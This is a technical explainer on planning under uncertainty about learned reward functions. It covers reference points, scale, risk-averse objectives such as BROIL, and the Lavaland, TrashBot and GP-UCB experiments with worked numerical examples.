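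To see why, let $c$ be the constant added to every reward, which may differ from one reward function to the next. The mean of each action rises by the same amount, $\mathbb{E}[c]$. The variance of action $a$ becomes

$$\text{Var}(r(a)+c) = \text{Var}(r(a)) + \text{Var}(c) + 2\,\text{Cov}(r(a),c)$$

and the covariance term can differ between actions. If $c$ is the same under every reward function, both extra terms are zero and the shift is harmless.

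Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed the problem when they planned for the worst of several sampled reward functions. If one of two actions has all its features set to zero, the planner takes it unless the other action is better under every sampled function. They also prove that shifting the features of every state in the training environment by the same vector leaves their posterior unchanged, so the evidence can't determine where the zero belongs.

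### Comparisons leave the level unknown

The problem is acute for rewards learned from comparisons, which measure only differences in reward. Uncertainty about a constant added to every item's reward therefore comes entirely from the prior.

Suppose a familiar state has a σ of 0.1 and a novel one has a σ of 1, both measured relative to well-known states. With $k=-1$, the novel state's penalty is larger by 0.90. Adding an unknown constant to both rewards, independent of everything else and with a standard deviation of 3, raises the two σ's to 3.00 and 3.16, so the penalties differ by only 0.16. If the constant has a standard deviation of 10, the difference is 0.05. The robot is now far more uncertain about every state, but its extra caution about novel states has almost disappeared. Penalizing the variance instead avoids this problem, because an independent constant adds the same variance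 to every state. But a variance penalty still fails in the example with actions a and b, where the constant isn't independent of the rewards.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example in which the penalty grows without limit as λ, a small constant that keeps the matrix in the penalty formula invertible, approaches zero. Two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Comparing the answers reveals the second weight but never the first, because the answers share the first feature. Before multiplication by a confidence width, the penalties are 10.05 and 10.00 at λ = 0.01, and 100.005 and 100 at λ = 0.0001. These large penalties nearly cancel when the planner compares the answers, so it behaves almost as if it ignored uncertainty.

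In an ensemble of language-model reward models, each member can add its own constant to the scores for each prompt. Suppose three models have constants of −5, 0 and 5, and otherwise disagree about the answers by less than 1. The minimum then always comes from the first model and the median from the second, so each uses only one model's scores instead of combining all three. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls such minimums and medians "meaningless" for this reason. To fix this, the paper adds a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pulls their average towards zero. Models trained on ratings of single answers don't need the penalty, because the ratings determine the constant.

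Reward models can still disagree after constant offsets between them are removed. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on top of one shared language model and reports that their scores varied substantially on chat, safety and reasoning prompts, in ways that constant offsets alone can't explain.

Some formulas keep the unknown level of the rewards but understate how uncertain it is. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) computes uncertainty from the features of each compared answer, whereas Zhu and colleagues use the differences between the features of paired answers. Suppose two answers with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) are compared 100 times, and both formulas use λ = 1 without averaging over the comparisons. The uncertainty of the second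 answer, before any confidence width is applied, is 0.10 with separate features and 1.00 with differences. It is smaller with separate features because that formula treats each comparison as if it had also measured the level of the rewards.

Even if comparisons determine every weight, the zero can still come from an arbitrary choice of units. Liu and colleagues test whether two answers differ by using a confidence interval for the difference between their rewards. But to choose cautiously among several answers, they pick the one whose own reward has the highest lower bound. Suppose the only feature is length in hundreds of words. A 200-word answer then has twice the σ of a 100-word answer. If we instead measure length relative to 200 words, the differences between answers stay the same, but the 200-word answer has a σ of zero.

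### Choosing a reference point

The remedy is to measure every reward relative to the same reference. If $s_0$ is a reference state, the score becomes

$$\mu(s)-\mu(s_0) + k\sqrt{\sigma^2(s)+\sigma^2(s_0)-2\,\text{Cov}(r(s),r(s_0))}$$

A constant added to every state's reward cancels in both terms. A Gaussian process supplies the covariance, and each state still has a single number, so value iteration works as before. To score a whole route, the planner subtracts a reference policy's expected visits to each state from its own, so a route identical to the reference has no uncertainty.

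This means that the reference acts as a default, and a sufficiently cautious agent falls back on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references, each of which produces a different default:

- **The initial state.** Its features become zero, so the robot tries to stay where it is when it knows little about the rewards elsewhere.
- **The training feature counts.** These are the average features the robot would encounter by following the written reward in the training environment. The robot falls back on behaviour that produces similar features.
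- **The log normaliser.** For each sampled reward function, the planner subtracts the logarithm of the sum, or integral, of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all possible routes. It then favours routes that compare well with the alternatives under every function.

Subtracting the log normaliser makes a function that gives high rewards to everything comparable with one that gives low rewards to everything. For actions a and b, the log normaliser is 10.02 under the first function and 1.31 under the second. After subtraction, the worst case is −1.31 for a and −4.02 for b, so the robot chooses a. This is close to minimising the largest possible regret, since choosing a gives at most 1 less reward than the better action, while choosing b can give 4 less.

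Using the training feature counts as the reference worked best in their initial comparison of planning methods. They think this is because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a route like those in training even when the test map contained a new terrain. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation.

The initial state is a poor reference if the robot starts somewhere dangerous. Suppose it starts on the moss from the earlier example, which is worth either 2 or −6, and gravel is certainly worth 1. With gravel as the reference, the worst case for moss is −7, so the robot leaves. With moss as the reference, moss is always worth 0 and the worst case for gravel is −1, so the robot stays on the moss even though its true reward could be −6.

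For learning from comparisons, Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector from the features and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. In their example, using (1, 0) as the reference reduces the penalties to about 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. They remark that subtracting a constant vector doesn't change the resulting policy, but this is true only for the mean reward. If the first answer's estimated reward is higher by 0.5 and the confidence width is 1, the cautious planner picks whichever answer is the reference. Their bound on how far the policy can fall short of the best one holds for any reference, but it is tighter when the reference is close to the best policy's features.

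Zhang and colleagues use acceptable answers, such as ones people have written or approved, as the reference, and subtract their reward before searching for the worst plausible reward function. When GPT-4 and people judged summaries of posts, the version with references beat the version without them in 74% of comparisons and lost in 17%. On a dialogue dataset, it won 36.5% and lost 30.5%. They attribute the smaller gain to the uneven quality of the dialogue references, which fits the idea that the reference acts as a default.

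*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) fixes the zero point for a different reason. Its method fits the reward model to the comparisons while favouring reward functions under which the best policy has a high value, for optimism, or a low value, for pessimism. This avoids computing σ. Without a fixed zero, adding a constant to every reward could raise or lower that value by any amount without worsening the fit. The method therefore requires the average reward of answers from a chosen calibration policy to be zero. The pessimistic version then pulls the language model towards the calibration policy, and the optimistic version pushes it away. The textbook treatment in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a calibrated value that stays the same when a separate constant is added to the rewards for each prompt.

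Subtracting a separate reference for each prompt can discard useful information if a system also compares answers across prompts, for instance to select the best answers from a large collection. *Poolwise* (2026) found that this subtraction replaced 23% to 50% of the 454 selected answers, depending on the reward model. The answers it brought in had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, against 3.15 to 3.31 for those it removed. Comparisons within prompts don't determine each prompt's constant in theory, but the constants in trained models still carry useful information. A cautious score can keep this information by subtracting the reference only when computing the standard deviation. Within a prompt, the choice is the same whether or not the reference is also subtracted from the mean, because the reference's mean is the same for every answer.

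### Changing the scale

Multiplying every reward by the same number can change how a variance penalty ranks options, as it can for the entropic score but not for $\mu+k\sigma$. This matters for rewards learned from comparisons because, under the sigmoid model, rewards are in units of the raters' noise. If noisier raters produce rewards half as large, the means and standard deviations halve but the variances fall to a quarter. A variance weight tuned on one dataset may therefore be too small or too large for another.

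Rescaling each reward function by a different factor is worse, because it can change even the risk-neutral choice. If we multiply the second function in the example with actions a and b by five, b is worth 5 under that function and a is still worth 0. The mean reward of b is now 0.5 higher than that of a. Measuring rewards against a reference doesn't prevent this, because each function's scale determines how much it influences the average.

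### Tasks that can end early

Adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless only if all policies take the same number of steps or continue forever with discounting. If a task can end after $T$ steps, a constant $c$ adds $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ to the return, or $cT$ without discounting. The constant therefore favors ending the task early if it is negative and prolonging the task if it is positive.

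An uncertainty term has the same effect. Suppose a robot is 20 steps from a goal worth 10, each step has a mean reward of 0 and a σ of 0.6, and there is no discounting. With $k=-1$ applied at every step, reaching the goal scores −2, so the robot does better by stopping immediately for 0. With $k=+1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, wandering forever scores 6, so the robot would pass up a goal worth 5 if reaching it ended the task. Both happen even though every place is equally uncertain.

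Suppose instead that the robot can reach an exit by six steps on gravel, or by a shortcut with two steps on gravel and one on moss. A gravel step is worth −1 and a moss step −5 under one reward function, and −4 and −8 under the other. Both functions make moss worse than gravel by 4, so comparing single steps can't distinguish them. But the gravel route is better by 1 under the first function, totaling −6 against −7, while the shortcut is better by 8 under the second, totaling −16 against −24.

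A robot that maximises its worst-case total takes the short cut across the moss, because −16 is better than −24. It does this out of caution, to limit its loss if every step carries a large penalty. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) offers an alternative that subtracts the demonstrator's return under each reward function. In the paper's grid world, the most cautious version of this method avoided a risky short cut that the version without the subtraction took. If the demonstrator used the gravel route here, that route always scores 0 and the short cut scores −1 or +8, so the cautious robot stays on gravel.

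Staying on gravel isn't obviously better, because the robot gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. When routes differ in length, the level of the rewards affects which route is best. A reference only determines what the robot does while that level is unknown. People could resolve the uncertainty by comparing whole routes of different lengths, because the two reward functions predict opposite answers.

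## Do risk-averse policies avoid the harm of a wrong reward?

A risk-averse planner can prevent harm only if its posterior is wide where the learned reward is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot must reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer writes the reward for a map without lava, and the robot then uses it on maps with lava.

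### Treating a written reward as evidence

In Lavaland, the reward of a route is $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ counts features such as grass cells and $w$ holds their weights. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average counts when a robot follows the written reward on the training map. If the true weights are $w$, the probability that the designer writes this reward is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)$, where β expresses confidence in the designer. Bayes' rule gives the posterior

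$$P(w \mid \text{written reward}) \propto P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}$$

where $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward that the designer could have written.

Suppose a designer can write only two rewards, one that sends the robot across ten gravel cells and one that sends it across ten grass cells, and writes the gravel one. With β = 0.1, a designer who values each gravel cell at 1 and each grass cell at 0 makes this choice with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. A designer with the opposite values makes it 27% of the time. If the two sets of values were equally likely beforehand, these percentages are also their posterior probabilities. Neither reward leads the robot onto moss, so if the prior makes the value of moss independent of the values of gravel and grass, the posterior for moss is the same as the prior.

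Computing $Z(w)$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a sample of possible written rewards. The other sums over routes instead, which amounts to running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces.

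### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared, under four conditions, a robot that took the written reward literally with one that inferred a posterior over reward functions and planned for the worst of several samples from it. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

| Condition | What the robot observes | Why the written reward is unreliable on lava |
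|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator per terrain, including lava | The weight on lava had no effect in training |
| Reward hacking | Three indicators from each of two sensors | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain | A linear regression learned the reward from 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and targets |
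| Classifier features | The output of a classifier applied to such numbers | The classifier knows only dirt, grass and targets |

In the reward-hacking condition, the two sensors always agree during training, so the robot can't tell which one the reward should depend on. Suppose targets are worth 1 and grass is worth −0.2. Lava is then worth 1 if the reward depends only on the sensor that mistakes lava for a target, and −0.2 if it depends only on the other sensor. A real target is worth 1 in both cases, so a robot that plans for the worst case prefers it to lava.

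Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava and show the rates in a bar chart. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it had terrain indicators and did about as well with raw observations. The result with raw observations is more impressive because nothing labelled lava as a new terrain. The three known terrains don't determine all 50 weights, so the posterior still contained reward functions that penalise lava.

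Both robots did much worse with classifier features. The classifier has to call every lava cell dirt, grass or a target, and one cell mislabelled as a target can attract the robot. If a map has ten lava cells and each independently has a 10% chance of this error, the chance of at least one error is about 65%. Inference is also harder, because the behaviour was planned on the classifier's labels and the robot has to explain it using a reward that is linear in the raw numbers. The robot must find weights that fit the behaviour before it can work out which other weights would fit equally well.

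The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from caution. The literal robot lacked both the posterior and the cautious planner, and no robot planned on the posterior's mean. The experiment used no human designers, and in the two conditions with indicators, the experimenters drew the written reward at random, so it could give lava a high weight by accident. Averaging over the posterior would probably remove some of these accidents without risk aversion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their cautious planner partly for its performance on the side-effects and reward-hacking tasks, which may inflate those results.

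The set of reward functions the method considers must also include a good approximation of the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue values. A linear function of those values is unlikely to represent people's preferences about dirt, grass, targets and lava, so the posterior could put high probability on a wrong function.

### Cautious planning while asking questions

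*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), a preprint, compares a cautious planner with one that uses the posterior mean. It builds on active inverse reward design, a method by Mindermann and others in which a person compares candidate reward functions on one training map. Liampas asks about several maps at once. Each question offers five candidates, chosen because the answer should be informative, and for each map the person picks the one that produces the best behaviour. The robot updates its posterior after every answer and carries it over to the next batch of maps.

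The tests used 12-by-12 grids with walls, goals and a linear reward. A program that knew the true reward simulated the person's answers. With a single map, the robot came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 questions but never identified the reward exactly. With several maps, it identified the reward in all three set-ups.

| Batches | Maps per batch | Questions per batch | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
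| 4 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 11 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

The ten answers in the last row are all to one question, answered separately for each of ten maps. Liampas also tried asking for one answer per batch, which would save the person work, but the posterior then did not converge on a reward function.

The cautious planners either subtracted a multiple of the reward's variance at each state or took the lowest of 10 or 100 sampled rewards. Subtracting the variance once worked best. When the variance is multiplied by 100, a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces the reward by a full unit. In Liampas's illustrated example of this setting, the robot stayed close to its starting position.

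In another test, each new batch introduced features absent from earlier ones. The robot needed about 40 answers to reach optimal performance. While the robot was still very uncertain, the cautious planner's return had almost half the variance of the mean-reward planner's, so its standard deviation was about 30% lower.

But the cautious planner earned much less true reward during that period in the main tests. It caught up only once the robot knew the reward, which made both planners optimal. The cautious planner's returns in these tests were more predictable but lower on average.

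This doesn't contradict the Lavaland result, because the two experiments measured different things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted contacts with lava but not the reward the robot gave up to avoid them. Liampas measured average reward and variance but not how often the robot did something seriously harmful. A cautious planner can do well on the Lavaland measure and badly on average reward.

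### Choosing how much average return to give up

Planning only for the worst case leaves no room to accept a small risk for a large gain. Brown and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable in Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning (BROIL). For a policy with return $G$ under an uncertain reward function, their objective is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[G] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[G]$$

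Here CVaR is the average over the worst fraction α of reward functions, and $G$ already averages over random outcomes. With λ = 1, the agent maximises the mean, and with λ = 0, it considers only the bad tail. (Brown and colleagues write α = 0.95 for the worst 5%, which is α = 0.05 in the notation used here.)

For a Gaussian posterior and the worst 5%, the objective equals $\mu - 2.06(1-\lambda)\sigma$. In the earlier three-route example, the robot switches from B to the safer A when λ falls below about 0.81.

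BROIL works with $N$ sampled reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_N$, so the posterior needn't be Gaussian. Let $d$ be the policy's expected visits, $\bar R$ the mean of the sampled reward functions, $t$ a threshold and $z_i$ the amount by which the return under $R_i$ falls short of $t$. The planner maximises

$$\lambda\,\bar R\cdot d + (1-\lambda)\Big(t - \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^N z_i\Big)$$

subject to $z_i \ge t - R_i\cdot d$, $z_i \ge 0$ and the usual equations for expected visits. Everything is linear in $d$, $t$ and $z$, so this is a linear programme.

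The second bracket equals CVaR when the planner chooses the threshold $t$ that maximizes it. Suppose ten reward functions give a policy returns of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and α is 0.2. With $t=2$, only the lowest return falls short of the threshold, by 1, so the bracket is $2 - 1/(0.2\times 10) = 1.5$, which is the average of the two worst returns. With $t=1$ or $t=4$, the bracket is only 1.

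Solving the programme took an average of 119 seconds on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 states, excluding the time needed to draw the reward samples. Drawing them may take much longer, because Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning typically solves a planning problem for each reward function it considers.

In one test, a factory has to decide when to replace the parts of ageing machines. The cost of doing nothing is low on average, but it has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and protected against the worst 1%. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced them at the second and third of four stages of ageing and always at the fourth. Across a range of values of λ, they found that giving up a small amount of expected return greatly improved the tail.

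Another test used one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator walked only on white cells, which left the penalty for red ones unclear. Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk, and with LPAL, which guards against any reward function within fixed limits, however unlikely. Both alternatives produced very random policies. The LPAL policy avoided red cells but didn't always leave the grid quickly, because LPAL is designed to match how often the demonstrator encountered each feature. The maximum-entropy policy sometimes moved away from the exit.

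The regret variant of BROIL subtracts the demonstrator's return from the policy's. For a linear reward, this difference is the sum of each feature's weight times the difference in how often the policy and the demonstrator encounter that feature. A feature that both encounter equally often adds no risk, even if its weight is very uncertain. The policy therefore tends to avoid red cells but doesn't have to copy the demonstrator where the reward is well known. As λ rose, the policy became more likely to take a short cut through red cells.

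Brown and colleagues report that this variant beat both alternatives on expected return and on the average over the worst 5%. But they calculated both measures from the posterior, and BROIL's linear programme maximises a mixture of the two, so no other policy can score higher on that mixture for the sampled reward functions. The results show how large the trade-off can be in two small problems, but not whether the policies avoid real harm, because neither test had a true reward to check them against. Brown and colleagues also warn that the method doesn't guarantee safety.

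### Continuous control

The linear programme needs a list of states and known transition probabilities, which most robots don't have. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore trained a neural-network policy by trial and error with the same objective. In each round, the method runs the current policy, scores the runs under every sampled reward function and finds the threshold $t$. It then adjusts the network to improve a weighted average of the returns. If reward function $i$ has probability $p_i$ and gives the policy a return of $v_i$, its weight is

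$$p_i\Big(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i \le t]\Big)$$

where the last factor is 1 if the return is in the bad tail and 0 otherwise. The extra reward functions require more scoring but no extra runs.

In experiments with human preferences, Javed and colleagues kept 20 reward functions from the posterior. If these are equally likely, the worst 5% is a single function. With λ = 0.8, that function gets a weight of 0.24 and each of the others gets 0.04. With λ = 0, it gets all the weight, and a different function may become the worst after the next update. Javed and colleagues found training could become unstable when λ was close to zero. In one navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2, although λ = 0 should give the best CVaR. Replacing CVaR with the smoother entropic score gave similar results.

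That navigation task had a region with a 70% chance of giving a bonus of 40 or 50, a 20% chance of making no difference, a 5% chance of a penalty of 40, and a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. On average, it gave a bonus of 5. The robot drove straight through the region when λ was high and almost entirely avoided it when λ was low. In another task, a robot arm also entered an uncertain region less often as λ fell.

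Javed and colleagues then learned rewards from human or simulated preferences between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot should collect trash in a white area and avoid the grey area around it. They learned its reward from three preferences between pairs of human demonstrations. In Reacher, a robot arm should reach a target. They learned its reward from five preferences, which gave no information about an uncertain region that sometimes lay in the way. Each TrashBot run lasted 100 steps and each Reacher run lasted 200.

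| Method | Trash collected | Steps in grey area | Steps in Reacher's uncertain region | Steps at Reacher's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL, which imitates demonstrated behaviour | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL, a version of GAIL averse to random bad outcomes | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Most likely reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
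| Mean of the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| BROIL with policy gradients | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because both methods infer a posterior in the same way. In Reacher, the posterior weight for the uncertain region ranged from −1 to +1, with a slightly favourable mean. Risk aversion reduced the time spent there from 13.5 steps to 1.7 without noticeably reducing the time at the target. This is fairly direct evidence that a posterior can make a robot avoid something its demonstrations never covered. However, the results come from only three training seeds, and the time in the region varied widely between runs. Javed and colleagues also counted steps in the region rather than harm, and in their earlier version of the task, entering the region was beneficial on average.

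The TrashBot result is harder to attribute to caution. The mean reward function gave roughly equal weight to collecting trash and staying in the white area. All the trash was in the white area, so the best policy for the mean reward would also collect as much as possible. The mean-reward robot collected little, probably because it learned to earn the easy reward for staying in the white area. Some of the 20 sampled functions penalised that behaviour, so the cautious objective gave the robot a stronger incentive to look for trash. Caution helped, but perhaps by making a good policy easier to find. The figure of 0.1 steps in the grey area is also unstable, since a separate comparison in the paper gives 2.0 steps for the same method.

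Caution did improve performance in the Atari game Boxing, where the agent had not seen the true reward, the game score (hits landed minus hits received). After learning from three preferences between poor demonstrations, the cautious agent averaged 23.9, and no other method averaged more than 1.7. The mean reward function strongly favoured landing hits and did not account for the danger of staying close to the opponent.

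Some of this advantage may come from tuning. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report results for the best λ they tried. They used 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.3 for Boxing and 0.15 for Reacher, which would correspond to risk weights of about −0.4, −1.2 and −1.5 if returns were Gaussian. Someone deploying a robot would have to choose λ before seeing which value worked. The tail fraction matters too, since λ had little or no effect when CVaR covered the worst 20% or more.

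### Unfamiliar things can be good

Lava was the only unfamiliar terrain in Lavaland, so avoiding everything unfamiliar was always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" if its designer hadn't mentioned gold. When the robot has no evidence about lava or gold, its posterior is equally wide for both, so a penalty on uncertainty applies equally to both.

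*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example that shows how much expected return an agent can lose by avoiding risk. The agent knows the reward of every tile in a grid almost exactly, except for one tile with a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After learning from demonstrations, an agent that plans using the posterior mean assigns a value of 8.0 to the route across the tile and 5.2 to the route around it. When the agent subtracts two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7, so it goes around. If the posterior is right, this lowers its expected return by 2.8. The example reproduces the avoidance seen in the earlier work with a newer way of computing the posterior, but it doesn't test whether the tile is harmful.

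Strong caution can even cause harm. Liampas notes that a penalty on uncertainty can make an agent choose an action that is certainly bad over one that is probably good. For example, with $k=-1$, the agent prefers an action certainly worth −2 to one with a mean of 1 and a σ of 4, which scores 1 − 4 = −3.

Brown and colleagues would match the amount of caution to the stakes. A self-driving car should slow down or change lanes when it sees a strange object on the road, but a vacuum cleaner can be much less cautious about a strange pattern on the floor. Even a car can be too cautious, if it never joins a busy motorway. Adjusting λ changes how much unfamiliar gold and lava the robot will accept, but it doesn't help the robot tell them apart.

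Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer. Suppose a robot will make ten trips and can use an unfamiliar patch that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 per trip. The familiar route is worth 0, so a robot that always avoids the patch earns 0. One that tries the patch once, observes the reward and then decides whether to continue earns $0.5\times 100 - 0.5\times 10 = 45$ on average. Asking first earns an average of 50, minus any penalty for asking. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, trying the patch would lose 450 on average, while the return from asking would not change.

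Liampas's results support this proposal, at least with simulated answers, because 10 to 30 answers made caution unnecessary. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018) choose questions by the risk of a large error in unfamiliar situations. Their method outperformed standard ways of choosing questions on grid-world, simulated driving and table-setting tasks. It also estimates when the robot has seen enough demonstrations to perform safely, so the robot can stop asking.

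Asking a person works only if the robot can represent the relevant difference and the person can answer before it has to act. A robot whose features don't distinguish lava from dirt has no reason to ask about lava. A car that meets a strange object at speed has no time to ask, but slowing down may be worth the lost time even if the object turns out to be a plastic bag.

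## When does it pay to seek uncertain rewards?

A robot that avoids every unfamiliar surface never learns which ones people would have let it use. A robot that plans with the mean reward has a milder version of this problem. If it overestimates the reward for driving over moss, it drives there, someone complains, and the estimate falls, but if it underestimates the reward, it stays away, gets no feedback and keeps the wrong estimate. A bonus for uncertainty makes the robot try options that may be better than estimated, so feedback can correct errors in both directions.

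### The value of information

In the earlier example with ten crossings, even a risk-neutral robot did better by trying the moss first, because it could use what it learned. The expected improvement in later decisions is called the value of information.

Suppose a familiar route is certainly worth 1.2, and an untried one has a mean of 0.7 and a σ of 1.5, like route C in the earlier example. By crossing the untried route once, the robot learns exactly what it is worth. On average, that crossing is worth 0.5 less than taking the familiar route. On every later crossing the robot can take whichever route is better, which is worth 1.58 on average, or 0.38 more than the familiar route.

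| Crossings left | Average net gain from trying the route first | k for which kσ equals the later gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.25 |
| 3 | +0.26 | 0.51 |
| 10 | +2.93 | 2.29 |

A risk-neutral robot should therefore try the route if it has at least three crossings left. The score $\mu+k\sigma$ leads to the same choice when $k$ is set to the value in the last column, because the untried route scores higher whenever $k$ is above 0.33.

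A risk-seeking robot would take the untried route even on its last crossing, but a risk-neutral robot would not, because what it learned could not improve any later decision. The same formula describes both robots, but only the risk-neutral robot has a reason to drop the bonus for uncertainty on its last crossing or when nobody will report what a crossing was worth.

### GP-UCB and its regret bound

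Computing the exact value of information is rarely feasible. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed a much simpler rule called GP-UCB, which is the upper confidence bound with a weight that changes from round to round. In round $t$, the agent picks the option with the highest

$$\mu_{t-1}(x) + k_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$$

A planner that picks the option with the highest mean reward tends to get stuck on one that is only locally best. Picking the option with the highest uncertainty, σ, wastes observations on clearly poor options, because σ doesn't depend on the rewards observed so far.

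For $m$ options, they set the weight to

$$k_t = \sqrt{2\log\frac{m\,t^2\pi^2}{6\delta}}$$

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 options and δ = 0.1, the weight rises from 4.4 in the first round to 6.9 in the thousandth. Because it keeps growing, the score of a neglected option slowly rises until the agent looks at it again.

The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the best option's reward and the chosen option's reward. The proof has three steps:

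1. The weight is large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every option's true reward stays within $k_t\sigma$ of its mean in every round.
2. The chosen option has the highest score, so its score is at least the true reward of the best option. Its own true reward is at least $\mu - k_t\sigma$. The regret in that round is therefore at most $2k_t\sigma$.
3. A large regret thus requires a large σ at the chosen option, and observing that option makes its σ smaller. The agent can't keep making large mistakes without running out of uncertainty.

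Adding up the rounds gives a bound on the total regret after $T$ rounds:

$$R_T \le \sqrt{\frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma_n^{-2})}\;T\,k_T^2\,\gamma_T}$$

Here $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance and $\gamma_T$ is the most information that any $T$ observations could give about the reward function. For a linear reward with $d$ features, $\gamma_T$ grows like $d\log T$, and for the squared-exponential kernel in $d$ dimensions it grows like $(\log T)^{d+1}$. Both grow slowly, so the average regret per round falls towards zero roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations* (De Freitas, Smola and Zoghi, 2012) shows that without noise, the regret of a related algorithm falls almost exponentially under some regularity conditions.

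The bound describes a long-run trend and is not very informative over short runs. For three independent routes, with prior and noise variances of 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound on average regret is 1.9 over 1,000 crossings, while a robot that picked a route at random and never learned would average 0.85. Over a million crossings, the bound falls to 0.12.

In practice, GP-UCB did well much sooner. On temperature readings from 46 sensors in a building, GP-UCB and expected improvement clearly beat picking by mean alone, by variance alone or by the probability of improvement. On synthetic functions and traffic data, picking by the probability of improvement did equally well. Srinivas and colleagues found that dividing $k_t^2$ by five improved the results on synthetic functions. In the example with 1,000 options, this lowers the weight to between 2.0 and 3.1.

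The theorem assumes that the true reward function is a draw from the Gaussian process the agent uses, with the right kernel and noise level. A second theorem covers any fixed function that is smooth enough under the kernel, but its weight is very large (above 480 by round 1,000, even if $\gamma_t$ is only 1). The prior variance is also at most 1, which makes a catastrophic reward practically impossible under the model. Regret is a sum, so a disaster in one round is acceptable as long as enough good rounds follow, though people whose moss bed the robot has destroyed may not accept that tradeoff.

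The most important condition is that an observation follows each choice, though it can be delayed. *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Desautels, Krause and Burdick, 2012) proves that, for one Gaussian process bandit algorithm, receiving feedback in batches increases total regret by only a constant factor, whatever the batch size.

### The same bonus without feedback

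Suppose a familiar route is known to be worth 1, and an unfamiliar one has a mean of 0 and a σ of 1.5. With $k=1$, the unfamiliar route scores 1.5, so the robot takes it. If the robot then learns the route's true value, on average it loses 1 on the first crossing and gains 0.23 on each later one, compared with always taking the familiar route. Over 100 crossings, it comes out about 21 ahead.

If nobody tells the robot anything, σ stays at 1.5 and the unfamiliar route keeps its score of 1.5. The robot takes it all 100 times and ends up 100 behind on average. The third step of the proof fails because visiting the route doesn't reduce the uncertainty that made the robot choose it.

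A learned reward gets feedback only when a person sees what happened and responds, so experiments with positive risk weights depend on how that feedback reaches the reward model.

### A bonus during training

*Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) adds a bonus for uncertainty about the reward when training simulated robot arms. The method, RUNE, trains three reward models on comparisons between short clips of the robot's behaviour. At each step, the robot's reward is the mean of the three predictions plus a weight times their standard deviation. New clips for comparison come from the robot's own experience, so they can include behaviour that the bonus encouraged.

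The bonus is small, at most about 0.06, because predicted rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the weight starts at 0.05. The weight then decays exponentially during training.

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on tasks such as opening a drawer, using a program to compare clips by their true reward. They added RUNE to PEBBLE, which already lets the robot explore before the first question, and to PrefPPO for the button task. The table shows the final success rates for the smaller feedback budget in each task, with standard deviations over five runs.

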